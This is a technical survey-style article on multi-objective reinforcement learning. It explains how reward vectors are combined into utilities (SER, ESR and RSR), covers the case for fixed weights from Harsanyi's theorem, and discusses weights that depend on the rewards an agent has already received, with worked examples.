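# Changing objective weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

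## Reward vectors, utility functions and the order of averaging

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent has several rewards, one for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators care about power output, irrigation and flood risk. The usual approach is to multiply each reward by a fixed weight, which sets how much one more unit of that objective counts, and add the results. Other authors let the weights change while the agent acts or learns, but they disagree about what should change them. To follow this disagreement, readers need a few definitions and, above all,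 need to know whether the list of rewards becomes a single number after each step, after each run, or only after averaging over many runs.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), and the agent receives a reward. The return of a run is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step late and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps late. When a task ends after a known number of steps, researchers often add the rewards without discounting.

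The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy fixes the probability of each action. A Markov policy depends only on the present state; a history-dependent policy also depends on earlier events, such as the agent's last action or the reward it has already collected. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) recalls the classical theorem that, with a single reward signal whose discounted rewards add up over an unending run, some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well as every other policy, so the agent gains nothing from randomness or memory.

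A multi-objective Markov decision process is like an ordinary one except that the reward is a vector $\mathbf r_t$, with one number for each objective. The return vector $\mathbf G = \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf r_t$ is the discounted sum of the reward vectors over a run, and the expected return $\mathbb E_\pi[\mathbf G]$ is its average over the runs that a policy π might produce.

Unlike two numbers, two reward vectors may have no order. If one policy averages (9, 1) and another averages (1, 9), each is better on one objective, and the rewards alone don't determine which is better overall. One policy is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one, in which case it Pareto-dominates the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it.

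Which policies are Pareto-optimal depends on which policies are available. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time. With only one state, a deterministic Markov policy must repeat the same action for ever, and among such policies all three are Pareto-optimal. If the policy may depend on the agent's last action, however, it can alternate between the first two. At γ = 0.9 alternation returns about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10) for repeating the third action. Randomness can replace memory of the last action. If the agent tosses a coin once at the start to choose between the first two actions, then repeats the chosen one for ever, its expected return is (15, 15). But each run returns either (30, 0) or (0, 30), with equal probability.

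Whether that matters depends on the application. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. They also consider a reservoir policy unacceptable if it has some chance of draining the whole lake, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

### Where the utility function goes

Ranking all policies requires a utility function u, which turns a vector into a single number. Many papers call it a scalarisation function. Authors generally require only that u be increasing, meaning that more of one objective with no less of the others never lowers utility.

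The simplest choice is a weighted sum with weights that stay put:

$$u(\mathbf x) = \mathbf w \cdot \mathbf x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

This is linear scalarisation, which Roijers and colleagues illustrate with a mine. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price, and the weighted sum is the market value of the haul. A linear function fits because the thousandth kilo of a mineral sells for as much as the first. It no longer fits if the owner would accept a smaller haul to have some of each mineral for clients with different interests. The owner's utility function is then nonlinear, and it matters whether one applies it before or after averaging.

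One can average first and apply u to the average. The name for this criterion is scalarised expected returns, or SER:

$$\text{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\mathbf G]\big)$$

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs on its servers every day. The company cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay, and one slow job among thousands hardly matters.

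Expected scalarised returns, or ESR, reverse the order. One applies u to the return vector of each run and averages the results:

$$\text{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\big[u(\mathbf G)\big]$$

The standard example for ESR is a patient who undergoes a treatment once. A good average outcome over many patients does not help someone whose own treatment fails. The same activity can fall under either criterion, as Hayes and colleagues show with a daily commute. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones, so SER fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time, so ESR fits.

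A third possibility is to apply u to every step's reward vector and add up afterwards. Mertens and colleagues call this returns of scalarised rewards, or RSR:

$$\text{RSR}(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf r_t)\Big]$$

Their example is a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, and the risks from separate impacts add up, so many light bumps are less dangerous than one heavy crash with the same total force. The nonlinear function should therefore be applied to the force of each impact, not to the total force over the journey.

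For a linear utility function the choice between the three is idle, because multiplying by a constant and adding can change places:

$$\mathbf w \cdot \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf r_t\Big] \;=\; \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\mathbf w \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf r_t\Big] \;=\; \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf r_t)\Big]$$

The left-hand expression is SER, the middle one is ESR and the right-hand one is RSR. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) also explains that SER and ESR agree because the weighted sum distributes over the expectation. The right-hand expression is also an ordinary single-reward problem, with $\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf r_t$ as the reward, so the classical theorem applies again and the agent needs neither memory nor randomness.

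With a nonlinear function, both equalities can fail. Roijers and colleagues give an example for adding rewards over time. Their function penalises any shortfall from a target of 3 on each objective, and two steps give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total return is (3, 3), which meets the target exactly, so its score is 0. If the function is applied to each step separately, each reward falls short on one objective and scores −1.515, for a total of −3.03.

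The order also matters when averaging over runs. If u is concave, meaning that further gains in the same direction are worth less and less, then $u(\mathbb E[\mathbf X]) \ge \mathbb E[u(\mathbf X)]$, as Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) state in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's SER score is therefore never below its ESR score, and the gap is how much variation between runs lowers the ESR score.

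Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. RSR preserves this split because it yields one number per step, but SER and ESR with a nonlinear function generally do not. The best action may then depend on rewards from earlier in the run, which is why Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, argue that the agent needs a record of those rewards alongside the environment's state.

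### An example with three actions

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that distinguishes all three of fixed weights, ESR and SER. A run has two steps. The first gives no reward, and at the second the agent chooses among three actions, which lead to the return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The utility function is $u(\mathbf x) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$. This equals $\log(x_1 x_2)$, so it ranks return vectors by the product of their two entries.

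| Policy | Return vector of a run | Average return vector | Score at equal weights | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 5 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Middle action | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | (1, 9) | 5 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Fair coin toss between first and third | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (5, 5) | 5 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 25 ≈ 3.22 |

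ESR computes the utility of each action's outcome before averaging. The products are 9, 16 and 9, so the middle action is best, and mixing in either of the others lowers the average.

Under SER the agent has to choose the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of the three actions together, so as to maximise

$$\log(9p_1 + 4p_2 + p_3) + \log(p_1 + 4p_2 + 9p_3)$$

The two sums in brackets add up to $10 - 2p_2$. For a given total, the product of two numbers is largest when they are equal, and the total is largest when $p_2 = 0$. Both conditions hold when $p_1 = p_3 = \tfrac12$, so the optimal policy chooses each outer action half the time and never chooses the middle action, which is best under ESR.

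With fixed weights of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the three actions score 1 + 8w, 4 and 9 − 8w. The first and third scores add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, and the middle action is never the best choice. At w = ½ the first and third actions both score 5, and so does any mixture of them. The fair coin toss is therefore optimal under equal weights, but so is taking the first action every time, which gives the second objective only 1.

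RSR cannot rank the actions here because the first step's reward is (0, 0), and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity whatever the agent does next. If one adds the same small constant to every reward before taking logarithms, the actions differ only in their second-step rewards, and RSR favours the middle action, as ESR does.

No fixed weights will give a person with the logarithmic utility function the middle action. Fixed weights can still suit someone who values the ninth unit exactly as much as the first, and that person should be content with an outer action. Two people who share the logarithmic utility function may still want different policies if one is affected by the result of each run and the other by the average over runs.

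The three criteria can also lead to different policies on larger problems. Mertens and colleagues simulate a firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for thirty days. Skill lowers a worker's dose, and harm follows an S-shaped curve centred on 25 units a day or 400 units a month. With ESR, the agent learned to move people between tasks so that everyone stayed near 400 for the month, though some days exceeded the daily limit. With SER, it rotated the two more skilled workers to keep them under 400 and let the least skilled one go over. With RSR, which here takes account only of daily doses, it mostly left people on the tasks that matched their skill. Based on the simulation's figures, the most skilled worker on the most toxic task then takes in about 17.5 units a day, which is safe by the daily standard but adds up to about 525 over the month, above the safe monthly level.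 Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, and there were only three random seeds, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration.

### The slope of a utility function as a set of weights

Fixed weights and nonlinear utility functions are closer relatives than the example suggests. Start at some vector x and change each entry by a small amount $\delta_i$. To a good approximation,

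$$u(\mathbf x + \boldsymbol\delta) \approx u(\mathbf x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf x)\,\delta_i$$

The slope $\partial u/\partial x_i$ acts like the weight on objective i in a weighted sum, because it is the rate at which utility increases with that objective. For a linear function, the slopes are the same everywhere. For the sum of logarithms, the slope for objective i is $1/x_i$, which falls as $x_i$ grows. At (9, 1) the slopes are 1/9 and 1, so the second objective counts nine times as much as the first. At (4, 4) both slopes are 1/4. At (1, 9) they are 1 and 1/9, so the first objective counts nine times as much as the second.

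The utility function stays the same throughout, so an agent whose weights appear to shift may have had a constant standard. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as one way to build agents that accept a sufficient return on an objective instead of maximizing it. As the return on an objective grows, its weight falls and the emphasis shifts to the other objectives.

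Some learning methods use the slopes directly. A policy-gradient method describes the policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ and nudges them, over and over, in the direction that raises the score. Write $J_i$ for the policy's expected return on objective i. For SER, Ganesh and Aggarwal obtain the direction from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\, u(\mathbf J) = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_i}(\mathbf J)\; \nabla_\theta J_i$$

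The algorithm weights each objective's gradient, $\nabla_\theta J_i$, by the slope of the utility function with respect to that objective at the current expected return. Each update changes the expected return, so the algorithm then recomputes the slopes. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows equivalently that the gradient of the utility is that of an ordinary single-reward problem whose reward is the slope of the utility at the current policy.

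In practice the agent has to estimate $\mathbf J$ from a sample of runs. Ganesh and Aggarwal point out that this distorts the weights, because the slope at an average differs from the average of the slopes. Suppose two runs return 9 and 1 on some objective. The slope of the logarithm at their average of 5 is 0.2, while the slopes at 9 and 1 average about 0.56. The training method can also cause problems. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives adaptive weights from the logarithm of a product, which is again the sum of logarithms. It reports that the nonlinear variants tested made PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, perform worse, because they conflict with the clipping PPO uses to limit each update. This finding concerns only PPO and does not affect the formula above.

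The approximation holds only for small changes. If an agent at (9, 1) trades a tenth of a unit on the first objective for a tenth of a unit on the second, the gain predicted from the slopes is 0.089 and the true gain is 0.084. But using the same slopes to compare whole actions gives the wrong ranking. With weights 1/9 and 1, the first action scores 2, the middle one about 4.4 and the third about 9.1, although the sum of logarithms is equal for the first and third and higher for the middle one. An agent that acted on these scores would jump to (1, 9), where the slopes are reversed, then jump back, and it would never choose the middle action.

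Finding the best policy first and then using the slopes at that point as fixed weights does not help either. At (4, 4) the slopes are equal, and equal weights rank the middle action last. The slopes are also equal at (5, 5), the average of the coin toss, so the coin toss again ties with the outer actions.

A change of weights need not come from the slope of a utility function at all. Different authors let quite different things move them:

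- the rewards that the agent has already received in the current run;
- long-run averages, or a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the weight on a constraint and rises for as long as the agent violates it;
- the accuracy of each party's predictions, where the agent acts for several parties who disagree about the facts;
- the discount rates of those parties, where some are more patient than others;
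- the wishes of a user, which Hayes and colleagues expect to change from time to time;
- the present state, as in the Option Keyboard, a method that Mertens and colleagues describe as able to change its weight vector at every step;
- the progress of training, where a language model learns from several reward signals at once.

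## The case for fixed weights

The main theoretical argument for fixed weights comes from welfare economics. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) proved that a ranking made on behalf of several people must be a weighted sum of their utilities if everyone handles risk consistently and the joint ranking never favours one option when all the people are indifferent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, where the parties may be an agent's principals (the people it acts for) or the competing interests of one person.

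### Harsanyi's theorem

In Pitis's version, an option is a starting state together with a policy to follow from it, or a lottery over such pairs. Each party ranks these options, and so does the aggregate, the ranking by which the agent acts. All the rankings must obey the axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness and transitivity: the ranking compares any two options and contains no cycles.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then p with some chance of r instead is better than q with the same chance of r.
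- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some lottery between p and r is better than q, and some other is worse.

A ranking obeys these axioms exactly when some function V assigns numbers to options so that the better lottery always has the higher expected number. The remaining axiom, Pareto indifference, connects the parties to the aggregate: if every party is indifferent between two options, so is the aggregate. It follows that

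$$V_\Sigma(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

where $V_\Sigma$ belongs to the aggregate, $V_i$ to party i, and c and the weights $w_i$ are constants.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people who each receive a fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale on which a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. An apple scores *a* for Ann, and a strawberry scores *s* for Bob. *U*(*x*, *y*) is the aggregate's utility when Ann gets *x* and Bob gets *y*, and it is set to 0 when both get coconuts.

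Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way each person has an even chance of the better fruit, so both are indifferent, and by Pareto indifference the aggregate is too. Equating the expected utilities and doubling gives

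$$U(\text{apple}, \text{strawberry}) = U(\text{apple}, \text{coconut}) + U(\text{coconut}, \text{strawberry})$$

Ann is also indifferent between an apple and a lottery that yields a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the aggregate utility $U$ must be the same for both options, so $U(\text{apple}, \text{coconut}) = a\,w_A$, where Ann's weight $w_A$ is $U(\text{banana}, \text{coconut})$. The same reasoning for Bob gives $s\,w_B$, and the total is $a\,w_A + s\,w_B$.

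The argument depends on the comparison of the coin tosses. The second toss guarantees that one person does badly while the other does well, and anyone who objects to that must reject an axiom. Disputes about ESR and SER as standards of fairness begin with this objection.

The theorem determines the form of the rule but not the weights, since multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the aggregate unchanged. Pareto indifference also allows negative weights. Pitis accepts this deliberately, so that if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the aggregate may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A stronger axiom makes every weight positive by requiring that the aggregate never oppose one person's preference when nobody else disputes it.

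The weights must also be the same in every state. Suppose Ann's utility has weight 2 in state A and weight 1 in state B, and a coin toss decides which state the agent reaches. One plan gives Ann an extra unit of utility in A, another gives her an extra unit in B, and neither affects Bob. Ann expects half a unit from each plan, so both people are indifferent. But the first plan would add 1 to the expected aggregate and the second would add ½, which violates Pareto indifference.

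If the parties share a discount factor γ, the weights carry over from whole policies to single steps. Multiplying each party's Bellman equation by its weight and adding gives

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(s) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i + \gamma \sum_i w_i V_i(s')\Big]$$

where s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary problem whose reward is the weighted sum.

Harsanyi took the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen dismissed it as barely relevant to that view (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2018). On Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's account, he objected that the utilities in the theorem measure attitudes to risk and need not be proportional to well-being. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about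 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, total utility is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same.

In reinforcement learning, utility can differ from return in the same way. The theorem supports fixed weights on the parties' utilities, which are fixed weights on rewards only if each party's utility is linear in its return. If Ann's and Bob's utilities are the logarithms of their returns, equal weights on those utilities give the ESR criterion with the sum of logarithms, which ranked the middle action, (4, 4), above (9, 1) and (1, 9). An agent can therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's axioms and still value an extra unit of reward differently as returns grow.

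### An ordinary learning problem

Fixed weights combine the objectives into a single reward, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, proves that under fixed weights, with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal in every state it can reach.

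Nonlinear utility functions offer no such guarantee. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the first step yields (1, 0) whatever the agent does, and at the second step the agent chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). Utility is $\sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$, applied to expected returns. From the start, the totals (3, 20) and (4, 1) score 4.16 and 4.17, so the agent should plan on (3, 1). At the second step the remaining rewards score 3.24 and 3.21, so (2, 20) now looks better. No policy, random or otherwise, is optimal from both states. A weighted sum would add the same amount to both options for the (1, 0), so the first reward could not reverse their order. (Remembering the first reward would also prevent the reversal.)

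Some increasing utility functions have no optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto considers a choice between two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), where utility is half the first objective plus the second, plus a bonus of 1 if the first is above zero. If the agent takes the first action with probability p > 0, its utility is 2 − p/2. Reducing p always increases utility until p reaches 0, where the bonus disappears and utility drops to 1.

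### What a weighted sum can reach

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) show in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, contrary to a long-standing complaint, weighted sums do not miss any Pareto-optimal policies when the agent may randomise and policies are judged by expected return. They consider unending runs with discounting and finitely many states and actions. In this setting, the expected return vectors of stochastic policies without memory form a convex set, so every point on the line between two achievable vectors is also achievable. This follows because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and these frequencies form a convex set.

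At any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (a plane, with three objectives) that touches the set without cutting through it. The direction perpendicular to the line gives non-negative weights, and no achievable point has a higher weighted sum under them. *A fungibility theorem* shows that in any convex set of policies, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some fixed weights. Unlike Harsanyi, it does not assume that the aggregate has a utility function.

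However, the weights may not single that policy out. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions in each, and γ = 0.5. From the first state, the undominated deterministic policies return (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). If the weights sum to 1, the first policy is optimal when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, the second when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third when it is above 1/2. Someone who wants (9.5, 5), halfway between the second and third returns, can get it by randomising in the first state. But this mixed policy is optimal only under equal weights, where it ties with the second and third policies at 7.25. A learning algorithm that maximises the weighted sum could therefore settle on any of the three, and the slightest change in the weights makes either the second or the third policy better than the mixture.

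Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for randomness to every objective's reward. The bonus rounds off the straight edges, so each choice of weights leads to a single point. Too large a bonus, however, distorts the original problem. On four simulated robot-movement tasks, with five random seeds each, their algorithm consistently outperformed weighted-sum algorithms without the bonus.

A designer can also change what the weights apply to. No weights on the two original objectives select the middle action, but the designer can add a third feature that equals 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. With weights of ½, ½ and 2, the three actions score 5, 6 and 5, which ranks both single actions and mixtures the same way as ESR with the sum of logarithms. With one such feature for every combination of state and action, a linear rule can reproduce any reward that depends only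 on the state and action. However, this requires a weight for every combination, and such weights no longer describe how someone trades irrigation against power. They also do not help when the reward should depend on earlier events that the state does not record.

### Limits of a single reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem that starts from the reward. Suppose a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several objectives. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So a designer who insists on one such reward loses nothing by using fixed weights, but many reasonable rules are then out of reach. Skalse and Abate list four:

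- maximise the first objective, and consult the next only to break ties;
- maximise whichever objective has the lowest return;
- count how many objectives reach their thresholds;
- maximise one objective subject to a minimum on another.

Apart from degenerate cases, such as one objective always having the lowest return, no scalar Markov reward reproduces any of these rankings.

No scalar reward can reproduce the lowest-return rule's ranking in an environment with one state and two actions whose rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At γ = 0.9, repeating either action returns 10 on one objective and 0 on the other, while choosing between them with a fair coin at every step returns 5 on each in expectation. The rule ranks the coin toss first because its lowest return is 5 rather than 0. Under any scalar reward, however, the coin toss's expected return is the average of the returns from repeating each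 action, so it can't be higher than both.

A cautious person might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists would model this by applying a concave function to each run's return, but Skalse and Abate show that no other Markov reward can produce the transformed returns. Another reward can only rescale the original returns and add a constant. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 and covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Exceptions exist in particular environments, such as a tree-shaped one where no two paths meet.

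They also consider instructions about what the agent is able to do, such as always being able to return to the starting state. In a known environment, one can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. That list may be wrong in another environment, and no ordinary reward captures such an instruction in every environment.

All these results require the reward to rank every policy correctly. The requirement is much weaker if only the best policy matters, because any deterministic policy without memory is optimal under some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on complex problems seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

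### A test on two small benchmarks

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many different trade-offs weighted sums find in practice. They trained a simple learner, MO Q-learning, once for each setting of the weights and averaged the results over ten random seeds. One version chose actions by weighted sum, and another used the Chebyshev function, which measures the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without weights.

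In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine loses a point for every step, and more distant treasures are worth more. The known Pareto front has ten solutions. With 11 weight settings and 400,000 training steps, the weighted sum found two of them, Chebyshev three and Pareto Q-learning nine. The two that the weighted sum found were the extremes, with discounted returns of (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for a distant one. These two covered 97% of the front's hypervolume, a measure of the region that a set of solutions dominates.

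The missing solutions are a loss for someone who dives once and wants a moderate treasure for certain, but they are not worth having for someone who cares about averages. Shah and Jeewa list an intermediate solution at (6.78, −7.46). Heading for the distant treasure about 85% of the time and the nearest one otherwise gives the same average time penalty and an average treasure of about 15.9. The learners in the experiment followed deterministic policies, so none of them could mix destinations in this way.

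The other environment, Four-Room, has three kinds of object to collect and an unknown Pareto front. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. From 64 weight settings, it found 12 solutions to Chebyshev's 9 according to the results table, or 14 to 11 according to the text. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. Shah and Jeewa recommend methods that learn many solutions in one run, but results from two small environments and one basic learner are weak evidence about weighted sums in general.

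Some of the trouble may come from the training method. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that the gradients of different objectives conflicted in 36 to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks, and that adding up the objectives early could cancel 60 to 65% of the learning signal. Its algorithm keeps the linear weights but applies them only after PPO has limited each objective's update separately. The algorithm produced better Pareto fronts than earlier methods on problems with up to nine objectives.

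### Four conditions

The full case for fixed reward weights depends on four conditions, and each proposal for changing the weights drops at least one of them.

The proof requires the parties to hold the same beliefs. If Bob thinks the coin favours heads, he prefers the toss that gives him a strawberry on heads, and the first step fails. Pitis suggests judging everyone's interests by one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead modify Pareto indifference, and obtain both a weighted average of the parties' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. Weights that change with the accuracy of each party's predictions arise from disagreement about the facts, which the proof rules out.

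The parties must also discount the future equally. Otherwise, the more patient party's share of the total grows as rewards are delayed further, so no fixed weights on the rewards can reproduce that total at every step.

The case for fixed weights holds only if utility is linear in returns. Weights that change in response to accrued rewards, long-run averages or violated constraints are usually used to pursue a nonlinear goal. The same is true of weights that a designer adjusts while training a language model, if the aim is balanced progress on every reward rather than the largest total.

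Finally, preferences must not change. Harsanyi's theorem combines one set of rankings, and a user who changes their mind supplies a new one. Lu and colleagues let preferences change between runs by training one policy that takes the weights as an input, but they hold the weights fixed during each run.

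## Weights that follow the rewards already received

The ESR criterion applies the utility function to each run before averaging, which suits a patient who will be treated only once. Other decisions are similar. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) describes a town that relies on solar power and must either build a gas plant or add battery storage. It will build once and then live with the resulting emissions and power cuts. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) mentions exploration robots, which get a single mission, and government budgets, where spent money cannot be recovered.

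An agent that judges each run separately can still favour a risky option. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries under the utility function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The average rewards are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to about 12. The second scores slightly higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because the rare outcome of (10, 2) has a utility of 104. Whether or not it is cautious, an agent that maximises ESR generally has to remember the rewards it has already received.

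### Why the past matters

Vamplew and Foale show this with a two-step run. At the first step the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does, and either way it arrives in the same state. At the second step it chooses between rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The utility of a run is the smaller of the two totals.

An agent that remembers the first reward picks the opposite one at the second step, so every run ends at (4, 4), with a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state cannot do this. If it chooses (4, 0) with probability q, it picks the opposite reward with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ whatever the value of q. Half of its runs end at (4, 4) and the rest at (8, 0) or (0, 8), where the utility is 0, so its average utility is 2. Under SER, a fair coin toss at the second step would be as good as memory, because the average return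 would also be (4, 4).

The slopes of the utility function act as weights, and here they depend on the accrued reward, which is the sum of the reward vectors received so far in the run. When the accrued reward is (4, 0), more of the first objective does not raise the minimum of the two totals, while each unit of the second raises it by one until the totals are equal. The weights at that point are therefore (0, 1), and by the same reasoning they are (1, 0) when the accrued reward is (0, 4).

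The three-action example from *AETDICE* behaves the same way. With a first reward of (0, 0), the sum of logarithms was highest for the middle action, which leads to (4, 4). When Kim and colleagues change the first reward to (2, 0), the possible totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). Their products are 11, 24 and 27, so the third action is now the best.

In general, if the accrued reward is $\mathbf R$ and the rewards still to come add up to $\mathbf F$, then for a nonlinear u

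$$\max_\pi \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf R + \mathbf F)\big] \;\neq\; u(\mathbf R) + \max_\pi \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf F)\big]$$

The agent must maximise the utility of its past and future rewards combined, not of its future rewards alone. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates this with a utility equal to the product of the total rewards for two objectives. An agent that considered only future rewards would choose (1, 1) over (10, 0), since the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already received (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is far better.

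An agent doesn't need to remember its accrued reward if that reward is the same every time it reaches a given state. Vamplew and Foale's examples are tasks that give reward only at the end and environments without randomness. Even without randomness, though, an agent may return to a state with a different accrued reward. Peng, Tian and Fain give the example of a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. At each step it can serve a ride where it is, which earns one unit for that neighbourhood, or drive to the other neighbourhood, which earns nothing. It can finish with (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). To finish with (1, 1), the taxi must first serve a ride in A and then drive away. A rule based only on the taxi's location can't reliably produce that sequence, because it requires two different actions in A.

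Fixed weights would not help the taxi either, because (1, 1), like the middle action in the three-action example, is never the best choice under a weighted sum.

### Adding accrued reward and time to the state

The remedy is to treat the accrued reward as part of the state. Vamplew and Foale trace the term "augmented state" for this combination to a 2006 paper by Geibel. When a run has a fixed length, the agent also needs to know how much time is left. For example, a taxi in A that has already served one ride there should drive to B if two steps remain, because it can still serve a ride in B. With one step left, it no longer has time to do that and might as well take another passenger in A.

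Let $V(s, \mathbf R, n)$ be the highest expected utility of the whole run, given that the agent is in state s with accrued reward $\mathbf R$ and has n of the T steps left. The extended Bellman equation of Peng, Tian and Fain is

$$V(s, \mathbf R, 0) = u(\mathbf R)$$

$$V(s, \mathbf R, n) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\; V\big(s',\; \mathbf R + \gamma^{T-n}\,\mathbf r(s,a),\; n-1\big)$$

In an ordinary Bellman equation, the next reward is a separate term added to the value of the next state. Here, the agent discounts the reward for the T − n steps that have already passed and adds it to the running total. The utility function applies only when the run ends.

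The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With none left, the first line is the definition of the run's utility. With more steps left, earlier events can affect the final total only through $\mathbf R$, so two histories that agree on the state, the accrued reward and the time have the same best continuation, even if their events happened in a different order.

Applied to Vamplew and Foale's example, the equation gives a value of max(0, 4) = 4 at the second step after (4, 0), and the same after (0, 4). The value at the start is the average of the two, which is 4. (Peng, Tian and Fain assume that the state and action determine the reward. The first reward here is random, so the average has to run over rewards as well as next states.)

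### Dividing a run's utility among its steps

Standard learning algorithms expect a reward at every step. Kim and colleagues supply one by paying the agent for the change in utility:

$$\tilde r_t = u(\mathbf R_t + \mathbf r_t) - u(\mathbf R_t)$$

Since $\mathbf R_{t+1} = \mathbf R_t + \mathbf r_t$, each term cancels part of the next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde r_t = \big[u(\mathbf R_1) - u(\mathbf R_0)\big] + \big[u(\mathbf R_2) - u(\mathbf R_1)\big] + \dots = u(\mathbf R_T) - u(\mathbf 0)$$

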